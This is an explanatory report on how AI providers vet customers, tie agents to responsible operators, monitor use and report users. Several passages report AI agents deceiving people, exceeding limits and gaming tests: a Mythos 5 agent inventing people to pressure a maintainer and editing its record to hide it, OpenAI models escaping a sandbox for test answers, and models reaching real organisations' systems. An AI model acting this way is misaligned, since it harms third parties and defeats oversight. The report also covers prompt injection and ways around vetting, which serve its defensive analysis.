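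Suppose a criminal group applied as a small testing firm with no accreditation. It would need a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. The group could easily set up a website, and faking a contract is not much harder, since redaction removes the details a reviewer would want to check. Finding two certified testers would be more difficult, because the bodies that certify them often keep directories that a reviewer could check. The beginner who breached 14 companies with coding agents would probably fail this requirement. A patient group could wait a year or buy an existing firm, and a dishonest employee of a genuine firm wouldn't need to do either.

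Even perfect documents would show only that the applicant does security work, not that the owner of the next target has agreed to the test. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this again relies on the customer's word. A small firm's contract may be for a job that has already finished. Applicants for Specialized Access, however, have to show that they are authorised to test systems of the relevant type.

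A provider could ask customers to prove that they control each target, for instance by placing a code on the server before the agent attacks it. Anthropic already has a similar check for another purpose, in which a customer who uses Claude through a cloud platform has to run a command or create a role in the cloud account to prove that they administer it. A check on targets would stop a customer from pointing the agent at a stranger's website and claiming to own it. This would be awkward for bug bounty hunters, who test other people's systems with the owner's general permission, though the owner could publish a code for them.

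Requiring proof of control doesn't prevent misuse when the harmful part of the work happens on the customer's own machine. In OpenAI's React example, the approved model wrote the exploit against a server it had set up itself, which the user plainly controlled. The exploit may also work on any website running the same vulnerable version, and the user can copy the file and launch the attack without the model. The provider can't tell from proof of ownership what will happen to the file afterwards.

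Anthropic's other approach is to restrict what the customer receives. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a specific output, such as a patch or an alert. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns any flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

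This depends much less on the customer's honesty, but a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic describes the product as scanning code the customer owns, but does not explain how it confirms ownership, and anyone can copy open-source code into their own repository. A buyer could therefore learn about a weakness in software that thousands of companies run. They would still have to write the exploit, which is harder than it sounds for an unskilled attacker, though access to another model makes it easier.

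### What applicants can find out

Anthropic publishes more about its criteria than OpenAI does. It lists the evidence it accepts from each kind of Red Team applicant, but warns that providing it does not guarantee approval. It aims to review Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. A refused applicant keeps access to the general models and any lower tier they qualified for, and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

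OpenAI names the factors it considers, but its main Daybreak page doesn't give their weights or list acceptable proof. Some vagueness is defensible, because publishing exact requirements would help impostors prepare. Withholding the results is harder to justify. On their programme pages, neither company gives the number of applications or refusals, or promises to explain a refusal, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews turn away many criminals, many honest researchers, or hardly anyone.

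Applicants have to guess from their own cases what evidence will get them approved. One security practitioner, writing in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), described being blocked in the morning and approved three hours later under Anthropic's earlier programme. The writer thought the deciding evidence was public work tied to a particular organisation, such as published research or conference talks. If so, the reviews favour people who are already well known, and a competent tester whose contracts forbid publication would have less to show.

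These decisions also affect competition. Axios observes in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. OpenAI considers usefulness as well as danger, including whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A large security vendor will find that easier to show than a two-person firm. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, likens Anthropic's scheme to a bank's customer checks and finds it unclear whether the company wants legal protection or is concerned about safety. Both motives probably apply, and they would lead to similar paperwork.

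### Robots and drones

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers robots in a category called "High-risk Physical Actions", which applies when hardware acts on Claude's outputs without human approval and could hurt someone. The first example is equipment that can "steer, accelerate, brake, or navigate a vehicle, vessel, aircraft, drone, or mobile robot" where people may be present, or on roads, on waterways or in airspace. The category also includes machines that could strike or crush a person, equipment that controls hazardous materials, and devices that act on the human body. This version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies.

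For these uses, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce limits such as maximum speed, maximum force and operating area. If Claude told a delivery robot to drive at 30 kilometres an hour but the robot's controller limited it to 6, the robot would drive at no more than 6.

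Uses outside these rules include household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could at worst cause discomfort, and plans or waypoints that a qualified person reviews before a machine carries them out. Separately, the policy forbids everyone from mounting weapons on drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

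The security programmes barely cover physical machines. Anthropic bans "physical-world damage" in every tier of its Cyber Verification Program, including the one for testing power grids and flight systems. OpenAI's Daybreak page defines permitted work in terms of systems, applications, accounts, networks and data, and does not mention robots or drones.

Anthropic's policy lists verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences but none for robotics, and it does not require customers to apply before they connect Claude to a machine. A security testing firm has to document its credentials before Claude will write certain exploits for it. A company that puts Claude in control of a mobile robot on a pavement has to follow the rules, but it does not have to show beforehand that it can.

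Models that anyone can buy are quickly getting better at robotics tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a simulated robotics benchmark, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. Whether the physical rules apply depends on facts such as whether people may be nearby and whether someone approves each movement. A provider would struggle to tell either of these from the text of an API request, so for now it relies on the customer to recognise when the rules apply.

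## Tying an agent's actions to a responsible customer

An identity check at sign-up connects a person to an account. The customer's agent may then use that account for months, and more evidence is needed to connect the person to a particular action by the agent, such as placing an order or deleting a file.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined case in which someone accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and the remaining main systems all report that they stayed within the user's settings. Nobody can establish which agent made the connection or on whose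 instructions, and a passport check would not help, since the FBI already knows whose house it is.

Ordinary business use has a milder version of this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who asked for a task, the model that chose an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Reselling adds another party, the reseller's own client. Permission given in the morning is also a poor guide to what an agent is doing that afternoon, so Surapani and colleagues want systems to decide whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it.

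*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys. A shared key doesn't show which agent sent a request.

### Know Your Agent

Financial firms and identity vendors call the remedy Know Your Agent (KYA). Zhuoqun Bian, president of the Chinese firm Ant Digital Technologies, told a forum in September 2026 that a financial institution has to ask who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it (Gordon 2026, *‘Know your agent’*). Fuller versions of KYA have five parts: a persistent identifier, an operator, a declared capability, a delegated authority and a record of actions.

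Giving an agent an identifier is hard because anyone with its files can copy it. A company might run a thousand copies of one agent. If they all share an identifier, nobody can tell which copy acted, and if each copy gets its own and is then deleted, no agent builds up a history. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Companies will probably need both a lasting identifier for the agent as configured and a temporary one for each run. Tying an identifier to one piece of hardware would prevent copying, but this is easier for a robot than for a program in a data centre.

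The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for its use. KYA depends on customer checks to identify the operator, because an agent identifier that leads to an unverified account doesn't reliably show who that is.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) drafts a standard form for declaring an agent's capabilities. An agent's operating boundary is written as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C), where D is the agent as one institution has deployed it. T is how much the agent does alone, from 0 (it only reads or suggests) to 4 (nobody approves its actions as they happen, and software blocks anything outside its limits). O is the setting in which it works, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls that contain it. A loan agent with T = 2 could collect an applicant's records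 but would need a person's approval before each change to the bank's system.

A tester can disprove such a declaration, for example by finding that the agent's permissions allow something on the A⁻ list. The declaration also expires after a set period, and a new model, extra tools or a weakened control can void it earlier. Its value depends on who did the testing. At the lowest of three levels of assurance, the institution compiles its own evidence, so everyone is again relying on the customer's word. At the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests.

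The last two parts, authority and record, have to travel with the agent from one service to the next, and companies use signed credentials for this.

### How a signed credential works

A credential is a small digital file that an agent presents as an employee shows a badge. To issue one, a company's server records the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, what it may do (the scope) and when the permission ends, then signs the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the company signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

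The agent sends the credential with each request. In more secure systems, the agent also signs a fresh challenge with its own secret key, as a passkey does, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it. Many systems omit this step and accept the credential from anyone who has a copy.

The service that receives the request should then check the signature, the expiry time, whether the scope covers the request, and whether the company has cancelled the credential. It should also record the result. The company can cancel a credential by adding it to a revocation list, which the service has to check, or by letting it expire. If the service refreshes its copy of the list once an hour, a cancelled credential can keep working there for up to an hour.

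Agents work so fast that a credential's expiry time matters a great deal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent system broke into that company, which hosts AI models and datasets, over a weekend in July. The attack log had more than 17,000 events, or about six a minute if the attack took 48 hours. At that pace, a thief could take about 8,500 actions with a stolen credential that lasts a day, but only about 90 with one that lasts 15 minutes. The drawback of the shorter limit is that the company's server has to renew every agent's credential 96 times a day, and if the server goes down, all the agents stop.

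Tying an agent to a responsible customer does not make the agent behave well. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential can establish what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do next.

### One order through four links

Suppose the machine-parts importer from the banking example has a verified account with an AI provider. A buyer in its purchasing department tells an agent to restock bearings, and the agent has a sub-agent place one order. Each party in this chain should pass on less authority than it received.

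| Link | What the check proves | Authority lost at this link |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The importer exists and holds this account | Any use that the provider's policy forbids |
| Employee | The buyer works there and has logged in | Payroll, contracts and orders above $20,000 |
| Agent | The buyer gave this agent its task | Anything except bearings, spending above $5,000, and any action after Friday |
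| Sub-agent | The agent passed on part of its task | Choice of supplier, spending above $800, and any action after one hour |

If every link holds, a supplier with a question about the order can follow it back to the buyer and the company.

An agent's actions can't be reliably tied to a company if an outsider gets hold of the company's access. According to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), Anthropic was investigating a report in April 2026 that an unauthorised group had reached its restricted Mythos model through a third-party vendor's environment. Anthropic had chosen its partners by hand, but that selection may not cover someone using a contractor's login.

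Often nothing links an agent's actions to a particular employee. If the whole purchasing department shares an API key, the record identifies only the importer. The company may not even know that the agent is running. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval and that directors are frequently unaware of it, but they give no figures.

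At the agent link, every credential can be valid while the agent spends the buyer's money on a stranger's instructions. A supplier's web page might contain hidden text telling the agent to order from somewhere else, an attack known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way to bypass authorisation, in which the agent acts on outside text with the human user's authority. The scope limits the damage, since the agent still cannot spend more than $5,000 or buy anything but bearings.

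The sub-agent link is the weakest technically. Companies commonly grant permissions with OAuth, the standard behind many buttons that connect an app to an account. Otsuka and colleagues judge that it handles one step of delegation well but does not cover longer chains, so the supplier may see a permission from an agent but be unable to verify the steps before it. If the buyer leaves the company, cancelling her login should also cancel the access of the agent and sub-agent, but a supplier that checks only the last credential would not know that it had been cancelled.

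The agent could also exceed its own $5,000 limit by splitting its spending among sub-agents. If it created ten, each with a limit of $800, together they could spend $8,000, even though every credential would be narrower than the one above it. Preventing this requires a running total at a point that all ten orders pass through. Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation, meaning what separately permitted actions add up to, among the main unresolved gaps.

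### Standards in use and standards on paper

The most mature tools identify running software. SPIFFE, a standard that companies already use in production, gives a program a short-lived certificate after checking properties of the process requesting it. The certificate shows that a trusted program is making a request, but not what the program may do or for whom.

Companies such as the identity firm Vouched also sell KYA products, but Otsuka and colleagues found that vendors use incompatible credential formats and delegation rules. The two best-known agent protocols address only part of the problem. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, excludes identity from its scope by design, although it now supports a version of OAuth. Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents find and talk to each other, leaves decisions about identity and authority to other systems.

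NIST is at an early stage. Its concept paper, which was open for comment until 2 April, consists largely of questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys (NIST, 2026). NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description that calls the follow-up demonstration project "planned".

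Singapore's cybersecurity agency covered identity spoofing and authentication in an October 2025 addendum, and the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Otsuka and colleagues list both documents but found no technical standard anywhere that covers delegation from start to finish.

Payment companies have more reason than most to agree on a shared way to recognise trusted agents, because a shop and a card network have to trust the same agent. On 6 September 2026 Ant International announced that it had begun working with Mastercard and Visa on a way to do this across their systems, through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. The collaboration Gordon describes has only started, so it has not yet produced evidence that the checks stop fraud.

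In regulated finance, an agent cannot be a counterparty until someone opens an account, passes customer checks and accepts liability. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* contrasts this with decentralised finance, where programs on public blockchains already deal with software-controlled wallets that have no such account. Agents therefore have the most freedom to move money in systems with the weakest customer checks.

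### Registering agents in law

Two legal proposals would go further and require registration. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company-like entity that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AIs, and the law would ignore any act done in the A-corp's name without the certificate. A registry would list these entities. Arbel and colleagues expect too few people to sign up voluntarily, so they want the law to require it.

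They call the link from an AI's action to a human "thin" identity and compare it to banks' customer checks. They also want "thick" identity, which means picking out stable AI actors that the law can reward and punish. They argue that AIs need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and would hold these through A-corps. An AI manager that shared control carelessly could lose everything to an AI with other aims, so managers would grant power only to AIs that shared their goals. Badly run A-corps would run out of money, and those that survived would act consistently enough for the threat of damages to influence them.

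The thick half of the proposal is speculative, and it depends on A-corps having enough assets that the risk of losing them deters misconduct. The thin half is more practical, but an AI that needs the certificate to sign a contract could still break into a computer without one. The human owner could also be a nominee, as already happens with shell companies.

Blycha and colleagues instead propose registering agents as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company, with legal terms that software checks while the agent runs. They argue that existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it. They acknowledge that participants outside the framework are one of its limits. This limit is serious because a criminal would have little reason to register.

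### When an honest customer's agent does harm

An agent can also do harm while working for an identified and trusted customer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, and developers let it switch off their cyber safeguards for this work. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise with internet access that it ran 122 times on seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

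AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them to leave real people alone. Its security team discovered the incident three days after the behaviour began and contained it within about an hour. Everything above the agent in the chain was in order, but the maintainer saw only what looked like human users. A credential scheme would have helped the maintainer only if the site had demanded proof from everyone, because an agent posing as a person won't disclose that it is a machine. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is a good reason to keep the record of actions where the agent cannot change it.

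Clearer instructions might not have been enough. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in later replays, AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test, and the model still went ahead. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Anthropic's replays all started from one chosen point in the transcript, so they do not measure how often the model would reach that point by itself.

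The intrusion at Hugging Face had a similar origin. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face had published its account five days earlier without knowing which model was involved. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

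OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations, in one case reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by 30 July had not noticed them. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to a testing partner called Irregular, was connected, so the models did not have to escape. Anthropic and Irregular knew exactly who they were dealing with, but neither knew that the connection was open.

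Credentials would have done little for the victims in any of these cases, because an intruder bypasses the service's check of its scope. The operator has to limit the agent, for instance by running it on a network that lets it reach only the addresses on a list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now sets out limits of this kind for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, these organisations must cut the test environment off from the internet and verify this before each evaluation. They must also state the permitted targets in the agent's instructions and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the agent goes outside them. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5, which would extend vetting to how a customer runs an agent as well as who the customer is.

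It is less clear who pays when such an agent causes damage. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, but ordinary law already covers some cases. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the Hugging Face intrusion, and accused it of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already acknowledged that the models involved in that intrusion were its own, so that part of the dispute will probably be about whether its precautions were adequate.

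## Watching customers after approval and cutting off access

An approved customer can change plans, lose a password or turn out to have lied, so AI providers keep watching customers' requests and the model's answers.

### From a log to a ban

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the records to prevent harm. The logs can contain the customer's prompts, the model's responses and the output of classifiers, programs that score content for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

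Trained staff then read flagged material in context, because software can detect a worrying phrase but misinterpret what the person meant. They can dismiss the flag, refer the case for closer investigation or decide that the user broke the rules. If the offence deserves a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately and may close the same person's other accounts. The user can appeal.

Providers also have milder responses. Anthropic can block a single request, warn a customer, suspend an account or withdraw an access tier. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company may also demand an ID when an account appears to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

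### Why most flags are wrong

Misuse is rare, so even a good detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are malicious, and its detector catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones.

Now suppose the provider vets customers and monitors a pool of 10,000 accounts, one of which is malicious. The table assumes a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag.

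| | All accounts | Vetted pool |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 1 |
| Correct flags, on average | 95 | 0.95 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.94% | 0.94% |
| Review time | about 1,680 hours | about 17 hours |

Vetting cuts the review work by 99 percent, but about 99 flags in 100 are still wrong, because one account in 10,000 is malicious with or without vetting. Better vetting would make a flag less likely to be correct, since it would leave fewer malicious accounts. A pool of approved security testers would probably also produce more false alarms, because their ordinary work looks like an attack.

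A second check that uses different evidence makes the remaining flags more likely to be correct. If it kept 90 percent of the correct flags and only 2 percent of the false ones, about 86 correct flags and 200 false ones would remain, so roughly three in ten would be correct. However, the provider would miss about 14 malicious accounts instead of five. Customer checks can supply some of the evidence for the second check, such as the customer's stated purpose.

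Monitoring customers after approval can also catch what a classifier can't. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins, which could help someone design either painkillers or paralysing agents. The biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because it targets known weapons and cannot determine a user's intent. Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions.

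### What the ban counts leave out

Anthropic publishes half-yearly enforcement totals. These come from its February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 updates:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

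Anthropic does not break down its bans by reason, so the total could include hackers, spammers and people in unsupported countries. One person with a thousand fake accounts could also be counted a thousand times. The small number of successful appeals is weak evidence that the other bans were right, since an innocent casual user may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. Anthropic notes that the 832 accounts in its cyber misuse study were only the cases with enough detail to assess. It banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025 alone.

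The counts also depend on how hard a provider looks. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2025, and 5,005 in the second. For the first period it described only hash-matching against known material, and by the second it had added classifiers, so better detection probably explains at least part of the eightfold rise.

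### How labs find misuse, and how long it runs

Threat reports give much more detail about far fewer cases. OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing such reports, and October 2025. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) include a large extortion operation run with Claude Code and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

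Some investigations begin when a provider's own automated systems flag a request. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, and Anthropic investigated further.

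Other investigations begin with tips from outsiders. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead on a Cambodian scam ring, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

Anthropic gives durations for some of its cases:

- A hacker linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
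- A French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.
- A researcher working on bird flu from outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only its weaker models.
- Operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, to train Alibaba's own models.

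These periods don't show how quickly Anthropic noticed the misuse. Anthropic would have to publish the dates of the first misuse, the first flag and the ban, but in several cases it gives only the window over which it counted traffic. Even a ban within a day can come too late, since one intruder in the same report went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. When an agent works that fast, blocking its requests as they arrive protects the victim better than closing the account afterwards.

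### Records the provider doesn't have

Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product. Only the wider pattern, including how the apps charged users for messages, exposed the deception.

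Finding such patterns requires old records, and some customers have contracts that prevent the provider from keeping them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. Hospitals, banks and law firms want these terms because they have duties of confidentiality. Automated checks still examine each request, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell, and the platform used a ZDR service to hide what the scientists were asking.

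Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its strongest models for at least 30 days. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies wherever the company offers those models, including on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. If a customer's Amazon account is set to zero retention, AWS blocks requests to any model that requires retention. With the same setting, Amazon neither stores prompts to older Claude models nor shares them with Anthropic.

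The retention rule covers only Fable and Mythos, the models on which Anthropic has found the least misuse. All the cases in its September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Stronger safeguards may explain some of the difference. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking abilities and turned to Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model.

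Many businesses found the 30-day rule hard to accept, and both companies are now testing or introducing compromises. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns in records that stay on the customer's servers, or that OpenAI stores under encryption keys that the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of the suspected activity. Customers who want both ZDR and GPT-6 Cyber must set this up. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the records can also stay in the customer's cloud, but the alerts go straight to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

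Alerting the customer makes sense when the suspect is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key. If the customer is the criminal, the alert goes to the suspect, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic would learn. OpenAI would at least receive a signal it could act on. Both designs make the earlier vetting more important, because a provider that can't read the requests relies more on having approved an honest customer.

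OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer's use of a model to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. It must first notify the customer in writing, whereas a bank must keep its reports secret.

Resellers hide users' identities from the provider, even when it stores every message. Anthropic found one account relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, with tens of thousands of exchanges in a few days. One of those customers used Opus 5 to write an entire grant application, in about an hour, for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Closing such an account cuts off everyone using it, but the account details don't identify any of them.

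### Split work and returning customers

A customer can also divide the work so that no provider sees all of it. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, another company's small model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for profile pictures. The chikungunya platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI (2025) found that one Russian-speaking malware developer spread the work over several ChatGPT accounts.

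Providers can piece these fragments together only by sharing what they know. Anthropic shared its findings about the dating network with the other labs involved, and with Apple and Google, which run the app stores. This sharing is voluntary, and the threat reports don't show how often a warning from one lab leads another to ban someone.

Bans often don't last. After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform's accounts and worked with partners to take down its relay networks, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities, while the platform's scientists still reached Claude through zero-data-retention partners. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably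 Russian, that had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models.

### Telling the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, about a dozen employees examined the messages and some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

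OpenAI's vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before contacting police. OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria so that it could refer a user who had not discussed a target, means and time, and it would now refer the same account. She also disclosed that the killer had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the killer's name became public. Verified identities would have made it much easier to link the two accounts, but OpenAI does not routinely ask ChatGPT users for an ID.

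Local police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns. A referral would have given them another reason to act, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred users to the police or other authorities more than 200 times, Rijo (2026) reports. It did not say how many of these referrals ended in an arrest, or whether the number was higher than in earlier quarters. OpenAI cited one case in which it alerted the FBI to a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including particular figures.

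Banks report on a far larger scale. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4 percent of the reports. Roughly one alert in 600 therefore seems to have led to a follow-up that the bank could see.

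The institute has an interest in showing that the rules waste banks' time. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank, sometimes finding it in a search years later when a name comes up. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72 percent said they had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Neither survey measured how many crimes the reports prevented.

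US law similarly requires AI providers to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps flagged images for review, even under zero data retention, and sends its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards them to the police. No general US rule requires a provider to report a customer who is planning a fraud, a break-in or a shooting, although Anthropic promised in June 2026 to report malicious activity.

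Banks also have legal protection that AI providers lack. US law shields a bank from a customer's lawsuit over a suspicious activity report, and a separate provision protects banks that share suspicions with each other. An older privacy statute lets communications companies give police a customer's messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but Congress wrote it long before chatbots existed, and it gives AI providers much less certainty.

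Jung Ho-sun (2026), a lawyer writing in an *AI & LAW* column for iNews24, argues that under Korean law a company may face legal claims whether or not it reports a user's plans for violent crime. No Korean statute requires private platforms to report such plans, but a company that stays silent may face a negligence claim. If it volunteers the user's conversations, it may face a privacy claim over whether the danger was urgent enough. Jung also finds it paradoxical that a company that screens conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looks.

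Courts in the United States will have to consider part of this problem. Victims and families of the Tumbler Ridge attack filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and students and staff filed 30 more in September. British Columbia then sued in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province wants to recover its costs and get a court order changing how OpenAI handles violent conversations. The plaintiffs still have to prove that OpenAI had a legal duty to warn police and that a warning would have made a difference.

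If they win, providers will have a reason to report more, and possibly a reason to monitor customers less. Legal protection for reports made in good faith would weaken the incentive to monitor less. Copying the penalties that banks face for failing to report would be riskier, because a provider afraid of penalties might send police every flag that its reviewers could not confidently dismiss. Police can read 200 referrals a quarter one by one, but they might not be able to do that with so many more.

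## What governments have required of AI and cloud providers

US law requires banks to identify their customers, but no general US law requires AI providers to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic check their customers voluntarily. The federal government has twice come close to requiring checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it never finished the rule. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two models, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

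### Who is renting the servers

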